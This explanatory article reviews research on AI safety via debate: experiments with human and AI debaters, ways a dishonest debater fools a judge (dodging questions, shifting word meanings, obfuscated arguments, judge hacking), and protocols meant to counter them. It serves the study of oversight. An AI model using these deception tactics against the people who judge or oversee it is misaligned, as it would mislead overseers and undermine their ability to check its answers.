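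The sessions most like an AI debate had no fines or checks. Each expert could give reasons up to three times, using their own or choosing from a list of correct and incorrect ones, and the listeners then read an anonymous transcript. The expert with an incentive to lie did so every time, so the listeners always faced two conflicting answers, but they still did better than students who worked alone.

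Good reasons probably help because listeners can check them. Suppose the question is whether x is 5 or 7 when 3x + 5 = 20. If an expert points out that 3 × 5 + 5 = 20, the listener can confirm the answer without deciding whom to trust. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, a second analysis of the same experiments, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that reasons helped students with low mathematics scores catch up with the high scorers. But even with reasons, students did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones.

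## How do dishonest debaters confuse a judge, and which rules help?

Reasons help a judge who can check them, but a lay judge often can't do so in physics, because the debaters rely on concepts the judge has never learned. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran debates of this kind at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. When a dishonest debater won, they worked out how and changed the rules. They published almost no accuracy figures, so their work is better evidence of how dishonest debaters win than of how often they win.

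### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The debates were about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water with or without a bubble. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but settled on physics because its concepts confuse judges, and they thought debate would have to work despite that confusion.

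At first, debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to more capable judges, who could question the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

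The team then set a target that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set it high because the theory predicts a systematic advantage for honesty, and a method can beat a baseline by a few points while still letting a skilled liar win often. A high target also saves time, since a handful of debates can show that a method falls well short of it. None of the larger human experiments described above reached 90%, although their judges mostly had easier material.

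From then on, the team tested new rules mostly among themselves. They also chose questions more carefully. A puzzle about slinkies, for example, caused trouble because videos clearly show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why. An honest debater who can't explain why something happens has no argument for the judge to examine.

### Dodging questions and choosing the framework

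In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often keep attention away from the flaw in their case. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges can hardly punish requests for clarification, since honest debaters need to make them too. The judge also had to remember which questions were still unanswered. Many debates turned into two people repeating their best points.

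Liars could also win by choosing how to break the problem down. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest argument often consisted of true claims within a misleading framework. In an invented example about the ice cube, a liar argues that the bubble takes up space below the waterline, that the air escapes when the ice melts and no longer takes up that space, and that the water level must therefore fall. Each premise is true, but the argument leaves out the ice above the waterline, which joins the water as it melts and exactly makes up the difference.

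An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking such an argument tended to do worse than one who got to present their own explanation. The team therefore wanted each debater to make a positive case and attack the other's. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a further remedy. Every round includes the question of which answer is better given everything said in that round, so the honest debater can dispute what the claims imply without calling any of them false.

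### How "displacement" changed its meaning

Another trick was to use a word in two senses. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the iceberg has 1,000 cm³ of ice, weighing about 900 grams, and a 300 cm³ bubble entirely under water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg floats when it displaces 900 cm³ of water. If the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the ice sinks until 900 cm³ of it is under water.

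| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 600 cm³ | 900 cm³ |
| Air | 300 cm³ | 0 |
| Total | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ |

The iceberg's displacement increases if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but stays the same if it includes the bubble. The water level depends on the total displacement, so nothing spills.

The dishonest debater needs both meanings. If the opponent denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say they meant the ice alone. If the opponent denies that the water spills, the dishonest debater can go back to meaning everything below the waterline, since an increase in that would raise the water. The honest debater can point out the switch, but has only a few hundred characters to explain it, and the judge then has to compare what a phrase meant in two places. Barnes and colleagues found that pointing out the switch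 did not work reliably.

The judge also could not simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because an honest debater with so little space will be ambiguous too. The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several other reasonable meanings, depending for example on whether the speaker meant volume or weight.

### Narrowing the debate to one claim

The team replaced free-form debate with a fixed procedure.

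1. Both debaters argue at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four claims and has 250 characters for the whole argument.
2. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. An objection they concede becomes part of that argument.
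4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate with the objection or without it.

The team had not settled who should choose the objection in step 4. To be cautious, they let the dishonest debater choose.

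They illustrate the procedure with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. In the next round, the debater claims that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are. In the last, the debater claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, this is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But the debater has then counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, the claim is false. The dishonest debater would do best to leave the meaning open until the honest debater has chosen what to attack.

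The judge assumes that at least one debater never lies or misleads. One clear lie therefore decides the debate, and the judge can accept anything both sides agree on. This is easier than weighing two cases against each other. But rewarding only perfect honesty could cause problems in training, because a model would have no reason to become slightly more honest.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

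These rules make it harder to dodge a question, but they make ambiguity worse, because a claim loses its context when it becomes the topic of a new round. The team added cross-examination to address this. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant, in up to 200 characters, and show the judge the answer. The copy has not seen later moves, so it cannot choose the meaning that best fits the current challenge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same idea as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to an answer.

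In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask an earlier copy of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" meant the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the displacement rises from 600 to 900 cm³, but it doesn't follow that the water spills. If it answers "ice and air", the displacement stays at 900 cm³, and the honest debater can attack the claim that it increases. The rules let the honest debater ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, so a copy that answers inconsistently risks exposing the contradiction.

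The copy might also refuse to answer or reject both options. The honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge the evasive reply. Barnes and colleagues only hoped this would be enough. They argued that evasion should at least put a debater at a disadvantage, because a debater who won't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to rely on it later.

Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. With it, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions have proofs that may be exponentially long, rather than only those in PSPACE. The intuition, given in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is that copies of a debater that cannot communicate still have to give consistent answers, which is harder for a liar.

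Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the point where the opponent made the statement. The opponent then settles what the statement meant, and the two debaters replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a debater who is losing could keep going back.

In the other version, debaters play in teams of two, and one member of each team waits outside. To challenge an answer, a debater has the opponent's absent partner answer the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The challenger's own partner then reads both answers and tries to guess which came from the person who had been outside. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate. The researchers had not tried this version, and a reader of the post pointed out that a debater who expects to lose can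 issue a challenge and win about half the time by luck.

Cross-examination may also be unstable in training. Barnes and colleagues compare it to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they make different moves, but any method they use to coordinate is equally obvious to the other team.

There is little evidence from human experiments that these rules help. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but they don't report how often judges were right when it was used. Michael and colleagues later went back to free-form text, so we can't tell from their results whether a stricter format would have done better or worse.

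### Errors that nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob could always point to the wrong half because he knew the true count for every range. If he had known only that the total was wrong, he would have had to guess at each of the ten splits, reaching the faulty number about one time in 1,024.

Barnes ran into a similar difficulty when she argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure differed between the pipes and so water should squirt farther from one of them. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, so the judge would have had to weigh the honest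 side's perpetual motion argument against the whole Bernoulli argument instead of checking one step.

Barnes and Christiano found that liars could deliberately construct such obfuscated arguments. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. The liar picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without solving a very hard factoring problem.

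Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular lie would succeed, because the honest debater could explain that finding the factors is much harder than checking that the test works. The general strategy they describe is more worrying. The liar picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both that it is true and that it implies the wrong answer. If the statement is false, so is the first claim. Otherwise the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a wrong answer. With a little care, the liar can keep splitting the claims this way and still leave only one false claim. After five rounds there are 32 claims, and even the liar doesn't know which one is false.

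Such arguments are hard to reject because honest ones can look similar. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, one was less than half finished after about 30 steps. The largest disagreement over any final step was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

Small differences in the reliability of each step matter a great deal in a long argument. If each of 30 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 74%. If each has a 96% chance, it falls to about 29%. A lay judge is unlikely to be able to tell 96% from 99% for a single step about buoyancy.

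Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They did not measure how often such arguments fooled judges, and they acknowledged that liars in free-form debates need them less because they can be ambiguous or evasive instead. Still, they concluded that debaters can be relied on to find flaws only when an argument is short enough to search thoroughly or when overturning it would take many errors. Experts are often justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to give a layperson either kind of argument.

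*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relies on thorough checking, so one debater has to write out the whole argument. For a large program, that means documenting how and why every part works, which gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead drop the requirement that the opponent find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

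In the last round, Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she got its direction right and loses the same amount if she got it wrong. In earlier rounds, a similar rule applies, based on whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave before.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, all of which must be true for her answer to be right. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a claim at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, and the judge checks the claim. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she does not benefit from obfuscation. If all ten claims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

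The same example shows a weakness. Suppose Alice is honest and Bob is lying. Bob can insist that exactly one of her ten claims is false, which would make her answer certainly wrong, while giving each claim a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the answer but only ten percentage points off on any claim. With a hundred claims, he would be only one point off on each.

The honest side's guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one where Bob can't be badly wrong about the conclusion without also being noticeably wrong about at least one of the claims behind it. The earlier example, in which two thirds of the published papers support a claim, is stable in this sense. To deny outright that most of the papers support the claim, Bob would have to give at least one of the supporting papers a probability that is 25 points too low.

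A mathematical proof can be very unstable because every step must hold. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them even if both debaters know the answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety and suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts separately. That seems reasonable for mathematics, but the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out were also long chains that a few errors could break. The new rules would help with those puzzles only if debaters could find more stable arguments for the same answers.

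The guarantee also requires an honest Alice to know whether each of her claims is true. Bob needs abilities similar to hers, because the proof builds his strategy by repeatedly consulting hers. His effort in the proof also grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. That factor is about a billion for ten claims, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get some wrong.

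Brown-Cohen and colleagues found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the theory and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, based its 2025 outline of a safety argument for AI systems on this kind of debate. The institute assumes, among other things, that arguments are stable and human answers are sufficiently reliable, and it acknowledges that nobody can yet make a strong case along these lines.

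The protocol by Li and colleagues lets Bob win by showing that Alice's case is too fragile. It covers the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee. Honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, and an honest Bob can follow the same procedure whatever Alice does. He may still need many attempts to catch a lie. If Alice splits each claim into 99 over three levels, and her argument is as stable as the one about published papers, he needs on the order of 4³ = 64 attempts, while a full search would cover about 970,000 branches. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about how human judgements work.

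### Has anyone tested prover-estimator debate?

There seems to be no published test with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models as an open question. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they describe as the first such experiment, using the QuALITY reading questions. Versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters played both roles, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human who judges the final claims.

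Training did not reliably make Bob's probabilities more accurate, and it hardly changed Alice's behaviour. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones they were supposed to support. Bob gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though he had access to the story.

Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale was not the only reason for the failure. But they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and training their largest model for 120 rounds took four days. An experiment with a model that can't break a question into relevant parts is a poor test of any rule about how to debate those parts. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou neither planted hidden errors nor measured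 obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

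## Does it matter whether the judge takes part or reads a finished transcript?

A judge who takes part can ask what a word means and tell the debaters which point is still unclear. Michael and colleagues let judges take part after running pilot debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. In those pilots, debaters could not tell whether they had refuted a point, so their opponents could bait them into arguing it again. Judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. Many debates ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been.

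Taking part also has drawbacks. A judge who takes part may pick up tells, and can provoke them by demanding quick answers. The judge's remarks also steer the debate. In Michael and colleagues' main experiment, the debaters could see how likely the judge thought each answer was after every round. This could help an honest debater find a misunderstanding, but also help a dishonest one find out which lie was working.

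A finished transcript hides voices, faces and delays, and many people can read it at little cost. But readers cannot ask questions, so a misreading like the one in the P and BPP debate can go uncorrected for all of them. Taking part doesn't rule out such errors. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges could ask whatever they liked, yet 17% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, or about four, involved a judge who had misread the question.

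### Four ways to make a transcript

A finished transcript can be a record of a live debate, a reworked version of one, or the output of a program.

| Method | What readers gain | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters write it live and nobody changes it | They see every mistake and evasion | Tangents can bury the main dispute |
| Debaters may take back moves | They see something closer to each side's best case | They don't see the moves that failed |
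| An editor prunes a live debate | They can follow the deciding argument quickly | They no longer have to find that argument themselves |
| AI debaters generate it | Each reader can have a fresh debate | They don't see the drafts that the program rejected |

A live transcript partly reflects how well the debaters performed that day. If the honest debater forgets a good argument, readers see a poor case for a true answer. Letting debaters take back moves reduces this problem and brings the debate closer to the theory, which assumes skilled play. It also lets the dishonest debater repair contradictions, which makes the test harder for the reader. The main drawback is time, which is why the OpenAI researchers did not let debaters take back moves in the quantum debate. Debaters may also keep revising until they satisfy one particular judge, and so fit the transcript to that judge's weaknesses.

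Irving and Askell pruned the quantum debate, which had a 3,000-word limit, to several hundred words by keeping only what led to the final exchange. They cut Blue's wrong figure for Grover's algorithm, the judge's expressions of disbelief and Red's early excuses for not writing out the operation. Readers of the short version therefore have less evidence about how reliable either debater is, but they know which exchange mattered.

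An editor who already knows how the debate ended can find the decisive exchange for the judge, which could raise the judge's accuracy a lot. Suppose a reader finds the decisive exchange in 60% of full transcripts, judges those debates correctly and guesses between two answers on the rest. The reader's accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80%. With pruned transcripts it would be 100%, although the reader's judgement has not improved. In the original proposal, the debaters themselves narrow the dispute, and each is trying to win. Tests with pruned transcripts can still show whether laypeople understand the last step of an argument, but they will overstate how often laypeople would reach it.

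Khan and colleagues generated a separate debate for every judge, even when several judges had the same question. Their program picked each argument from 16 drafts before the opponent saw it. An additional round took only 30 to 60 seconds.

### Do the judge's questions improve accuracy?

Khan and colleagues compared the two formats. In static debates, human judges read all three rounds and then decided. In interactive debates, they could also comment or ask questions between rounds, and both debaters saw these messages. The researchers rotated the debate questions between formats so that a difference between judges or questions would not look like an effect of the format.

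Human judges were right 88% of the time in both formats. Each format had roughly 240 verdicts, so if the verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 92% for each format and about −6 to +6 points for the difference between them. The results therefore don't rule out that the judges' questions raised or lowered accuracy by several points.

The researchers found this surprising, since questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is unclear. Their judges may have had little need to ask, because the stories were in plain English and the debaters supplied quotations without being prompted. The judge in the quantum example, by contrast, had to ask what the question meant. Fixed three-round debates also can't end too early, which was one of the problems in Michael and colleagues' pilot. In 5% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest AI debater had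 failed to address the judge's questions. Only the interactive debates had such questions, so this probably happened in about one in ten of their wrong verdicts.

A judge's questions may matter more when the adviser has no opponent. Debate beat consultancy in both formats, but a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in 1,000 in the static format and one time in 20 in the interactive format. In the static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the adviser and a person later read the transcript. The weaker evidence in the interactive format is consistent with a smaller gap, perhaps because people's own questions partly made up for the missing opponent. However, Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the static and interactive versions of either method.

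Their results with AI judges support the same conclusion. More rounds of questioning made those judges more accurate after consultancies, but more rounds of debate did not help. On a larger set of 400 questions, every AI judge did worse with interactive debates than with static ones. But GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the debaters for all of the judges, so the weaker judges were reading answers to questions they had not asked.

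### When does pooling verdicts help?

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of combining several people's verdicts on the same question. They had between four and eight human verdicts on each question in each format. The best methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The highest figure came from combining six verdicts on static debates and amounts to one mistake in 47 questions.

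*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggested majority votes because of Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem implies that if voters are right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. Independence is the harder condition to meet when everyone reads the same text.

The table compares two imaginary sets of debates. In both, a single reader is right 88% of the time. In the first column of results, each reader has an independent 88% chance of being right about every debate. In the second, 90% of the debates are clear, and readers get them right 96% of the time. The other 10% contain a convincing lie, and readers get those right only 16% of the time.

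| Readers voting | All debates equally hard | One debate in ten misleads most readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 90.3% |

With more readers, the figure in the last column settles at 90%, because most readers of the misleading debates believe the same lie. Adding up the readers' confidence would not help if the lie also made them confident.

Khan and colleagues' results look much more like the middle column, but their judges had read separately generated debates. An honest debater that chose a bad quotation in one debate might have chosen a better one in another. The researchers say they do not know whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. So we cannot infer from the 98% how accurate six readers of a single transcript would be.

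Shared errors can limit the benefit of combining votes, even when all the votes come from one AI judge. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts three times, a majority vote raised its accuracy by four points and removed 19% of its errors, implying an error rate of about 21% before voting. If the errors had been independent, three votes would have cut that rate to about 11%, but it fell only to 17%, and further votes did not help. After consultancies, voting slightly reduced accuracy.

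People differ from one another more than repeated runs of a model do, but they still share intuitions and biases. Carro and colleagues warn that an AI system might learn to exploit these, which is called judge hacking. A debater trained to persuade most people would tend to find the errors that most people share, which a majority vote cannot remove.

### Rounds, length and speaking order

Khan and colleagues used three rounds so that debaters could state their case, criticize the other side and answer the criticism. More rounds give the honest side more chances to produce missing evidence, but they also give the liar more chances and make the transcript longer and harder to follow. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect on their AI judges' accuracy, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds.

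*When Order Matters* (2026) reports a gain from more rounds in a different kind of debate, in which three AI models discussed difficult science questions without a judge and could revise their answers. In a 50-question trial, most of the improvement in the majority's answer came by the fourth round. This is weak evidence about debates in which opponents are not allowed to change sides.

Michael and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a safeguard for human judges who control the length of a debate. Judges would have to wait at least one more round after the opening round, or after changing their minds, before ending the debate. This rule would have prevented the premature endings behind a third of the judges' wrong verdicts, though the judges might still have reached the wrong verdicts.

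Length limits stop a debater from winning by writing more. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between models with target lengths of 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and their AI judge favored the longer arguments, so the researchers rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words where they could. People seem less sensitive to length. In an earlier trial, some human judges read arguments of 80 to 110 words and others read 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout the researchers' trials with versions of GPT-4.

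Whether debaters write at the same time or take turns affects what a dishonest debater can prepare for. Michael and colleagues had both sides write their opening statements simultaneously. If one side had opened first, it might have framed the question, and a dishonest debater who went second could have built a story around the honest case. After the opening statements, the debaters alternated, which made the argument easier to follow. Khan and colleagues kept every round simultaneous, so neither side could answer the other until the next round. This removes the advantage of speaking last, but both sides can make claims in the final round that nobody answers. Neither team compared the two arrangements with human judges.

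The order in which a judge sees the two sides can also affect accuracy. A judge who recognizes the truth in 70% of debates and picks the side shown first in the rest will score 100% if the honest debater always comes first, but 70% if the honest debater always comes second. Showing each debate in both orders gives an average of 85%. Khan and colleagues did this for their AI judges, some of which strongly favored one position. Their human judges showed little such bias when reading debates. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders made little difference to accuracy, as expected if the honest side was already first about half the time.

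Swapping the two sides is easier with a finished transcript. For static debates, Khan and colleagues wrote prompts that left out the opponent's name and the letters A and B, so the AI debaters never used them in their arguments. A program could then swap the sides without changing the text. In interactive debates, people addressed the debaters by name, so the researchers had to run a new debate for each arrangement.

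### One judge asks and others read

The quantum debate combined the two approaches, with one judge asking questions and new judges reading the transcript. The questioner can clear up confusions that many laypeople would share, and the readers never see the debaters. But the design cannot help a reader whose confusion the questioner did not share, and it can pass on the questioner's opinion.

Khan and colleagues ran into this second problem when they reused Michael and colleagues' human debates to train an AI judge. They deleted the human judge's last message because it often said which answer the judge favoured. In their own interactive debates, AI judges gave more realistic confidence estimates, and the researchers suspected this was because the models could read the human judges' comments. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time, so a reader who could tell from the comments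 which answer they favoured would also score 84% by copying them and ignoring the debate.

An experiment could separate the effect of questions from the effect of tells by randomly assigning people to six roles. The debates would take place in person, and half would allow questions.

| Role | Does a judge question the debaters? | How the person follows the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Yes | In the room, asking questions |
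| Silent observer | Yes | In the room |
| Reader | Yes | Full transcript |
| Reader of an edited transcript | Yes | Transcript without the questioner's opinions |
| Silent observer | No | In the room |
| Reader | No | Full transcript |

Everyone would give a verdict privately. In the debates without questions, silent observers and readers would receive the same words, so any difference in accuracy would come from what the observers could see and hear. Comparing readers of the edited transcripts with readers of the debates without questions would show whether questions improve the argument itself. The difference in accuracy between readers of the two kinds of transcript with questions would measure how much the questioner's opinions influence them. If questioners did better than silent observers in the same room, that would show the value of asking one's own questions.

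The debates would need to cover technical subjects that laypeople easily misread, since stories may leave too little to clarify. Debaters should have the same total number of words whether or not judges can ask questions, and each pair should argue both sides equally often across different topics. Afterwards, judges could restate the debate question in their own words, which would show directly whether asking questions had prevented misunderstandings.

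Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need hundreds of debates, even though extra readers are cheap. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 90% with a probability of 80% takes about 680 independent verdicts per group, and verdicts from readers of the same transcript are not independent. If the correlation between their verdicts were 0.3, ten readers would provide only as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent ones. With ten readers per transcript, the experiment would need about 250 debates with questions and another 250 without.

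## What gives the dishonest side away apart from its argument?

Readers of a finished transcript may notice that one side gives exact figures while the other keeps saying "probably", even though they cannot hear a debater hesitate. Tells like this let a judge pick the honest debater without following the argument, but a better liar could avoid them.

Suppose the dishonest debater's manner gives them away in 40% of debates, and the judge gets all of those right. In the other 60%, the judge must rely on the argument alone and is right 65% of the time. Overall accuracy is 40% + 39% = 79%. If the dishonest debater learns to lie without giving themselves away, accuracy drops to 65%, although the judge, the questions and the rules are the same. Training that rewards winning would push an AI system to learn this, so an experiment with clumsy liars can overstate how well its rules would work in training.

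### Where tells come from

| Source of the tell | Examples | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Live behaviour | Tone of voice, eye contact, delays, trouble inventing details on the spot | Let judges read a finished transcript |
| Writing | Length, exact figures, hedging, number of quotations, a half-hearted defence | Limit length, and use debaters who lie well |
| Design of the experiment | The judge has met the debater or the text before, or the correct answer is the more detailed one | Use new texts and debaters for each judgment, and write the two answers to match |

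A judge can sometimes force a dishonest player into revealing the lie. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe a trick that ruins the cat-or-dog game. The judge asks both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the photograph as they can. The honest player can list what is there, but the liar has to invent details that fit a different animal, which few people can do quickly and fluently. The judge can then choose the more fluent player without checking any pixels. The trick was one reason Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version of the experiment. It would probably not work on a language model, which can write an invented list as quickly as a true one.

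Leaks in an experiment's design can be harder to spot because each debate may look fine on its own. A judge who sees two debates about the same story can use facts from one to judge the other. If the experimenters give the honest and dishonest debaters different instructions, phrases from those instructions may turn up in the speeches. Carro and colleagues avoided several such problems in their human experiments on unfamiliar technology. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn a debater's habits. Copies of the same model wrote both sides.

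### How well do people detect lies?

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were correct about 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, since they tended to believe what they were told.

Accuracy in judging honesty was 50.5% with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both. In ten experimental comparisons, people were more accurate with written transcripts than with silent video. Accuracy with transcripts did not differ significantly from accuracy with recordings that had sound.

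*I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) gives more recent figures for transcripts. Each of the 246 participants judged eight accounts of a bad experience, half of them invented, as text, sound or video. Those who read transcripts recognized 58.8% of the true accounts and 39.5% of the false ones, an average of 49%. The format made no significant difference. Most people therefore learn little from the face and voice that a finished transcript hides.

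A debate judge has an easier task than these participants, because the judge can compare two speakers and knows that exactly one of them is defending the wrong answer. On standard statistical assumptions, a judge with the ability that Bond and DePaulo measured would pick the honest speaker about 57% of the time. If three rounds gave the judge three independent chances to notice signs of dishonesty, the figure would be about 62%.

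Ordinary lie detection therefore can't explain why judges were right in 84% of Michael and colleagues' human debates. But its advantage of 7 to 12 points over guessing is still meaningful, because debate beat consultancy by only about 10 points in several experiments. Tells may not explain that gap, since consultants have them too, but they could account for part of the judges' accuracy in both debate and consultancy.

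Some features of live debates should make lies easier to detect. Bond and DePaulo found that people did slightly better when the liar had no time to prepare, as happens when a judge asks an unexpected question. People who had seen the speaker before were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. In Michael and colleagues' study, 19 people shared the roles of debater and judge and sometimes sat in the same room. Each debated about 16 times on average in the human debates alone, so they had some chance to learn one another's habits. But Bond and DePaulo also found that people who talked to the liar did not detect lies significantly better than people who only watched.

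Better knowledge of tells might not help judges much. *Deceptively simple … The "deception-general" ability* summarizes a 2003 review of 158 possible cues to lying. A few cues, such as vocal pitch and response length, predicted lies, but so weakly that they were of almost no practical use. Many popular beliefs about how liars behave are also wrong. Most of Bogaard and colleagues' participants thought that liars correct themselves more often than truth-tellers, but research suggests that they do so less.

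*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* reports that the amount of detail seems to be the best verbal cue to deception, since truth-tellers typically give more. But it calls this cue unsuitable for lie detection, partly because somebody has to transcribe the interview and count the details. That objection doesn't apply to written debates, where software could count them, but an AI debater can easily add invented details.

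Looking for details can also backfire. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 23% of observers told to look for detail recognized a deceptive interviewee as a liar, compared with 43% of those given no instructions about cues. This result comes from a single deceptive interviewee, who may have been unusually good at supplying details.

Tells can also count against the honest side. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined 153 samples and found a correlation of 0.59 between judging someone deceptive and judging them incompetent. An honest expert who makes mistakes, as Blue did in the quantum debate, may therefore look like the liar.

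### Why weak defences inflate accuracy

A model that argues feebly for a wrong answer affects an experiment much as a nervous human liar does. Developers train language models to be honest, among other things, and this training affects how the models debate. Khan and colleagues' debaters, for example, often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues worried that a truthful model would drift towards its opponent's position and end up making the same claim in different words, so they told each debater to stick to the broader position behind its claim.

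A single unselected draft may give a poor idea of how well a model can deceive. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several drafts by their consultants, the consultants became more persuasive mainly on the wrong answers. The researchers suggest this is likely because the models were already good at defending correct answers, while selection let them explore deceptive approaches.

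Human liars may also play below their best. In a cat-or-dog game that Irving and Askell published, the liar claimed the animal was behind some bricks. The honest player marked a rectangle where the edge of the bricks should have been and said the area inside was all one colour. The liar then resigned, although they could have claimed the edge was just outside the rectangle.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters, too, may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. Reading the transcripts doesn't show whether they did, because a researcher would have to think of a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

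### Do AI debaters argue better for what they believe?

A model that believes a wrong answer can defend it without lying. If its opponent is a copy of the same model, the opponent argues for the correct answer without believing it. When Kenton and colleagues let an AI consultant choose its side, it chose correctly on 88% of questions based on a text. If those choices reflect what the model believes, then on the other 12% any sign of disbelief would come from the debater defending the correct answer.

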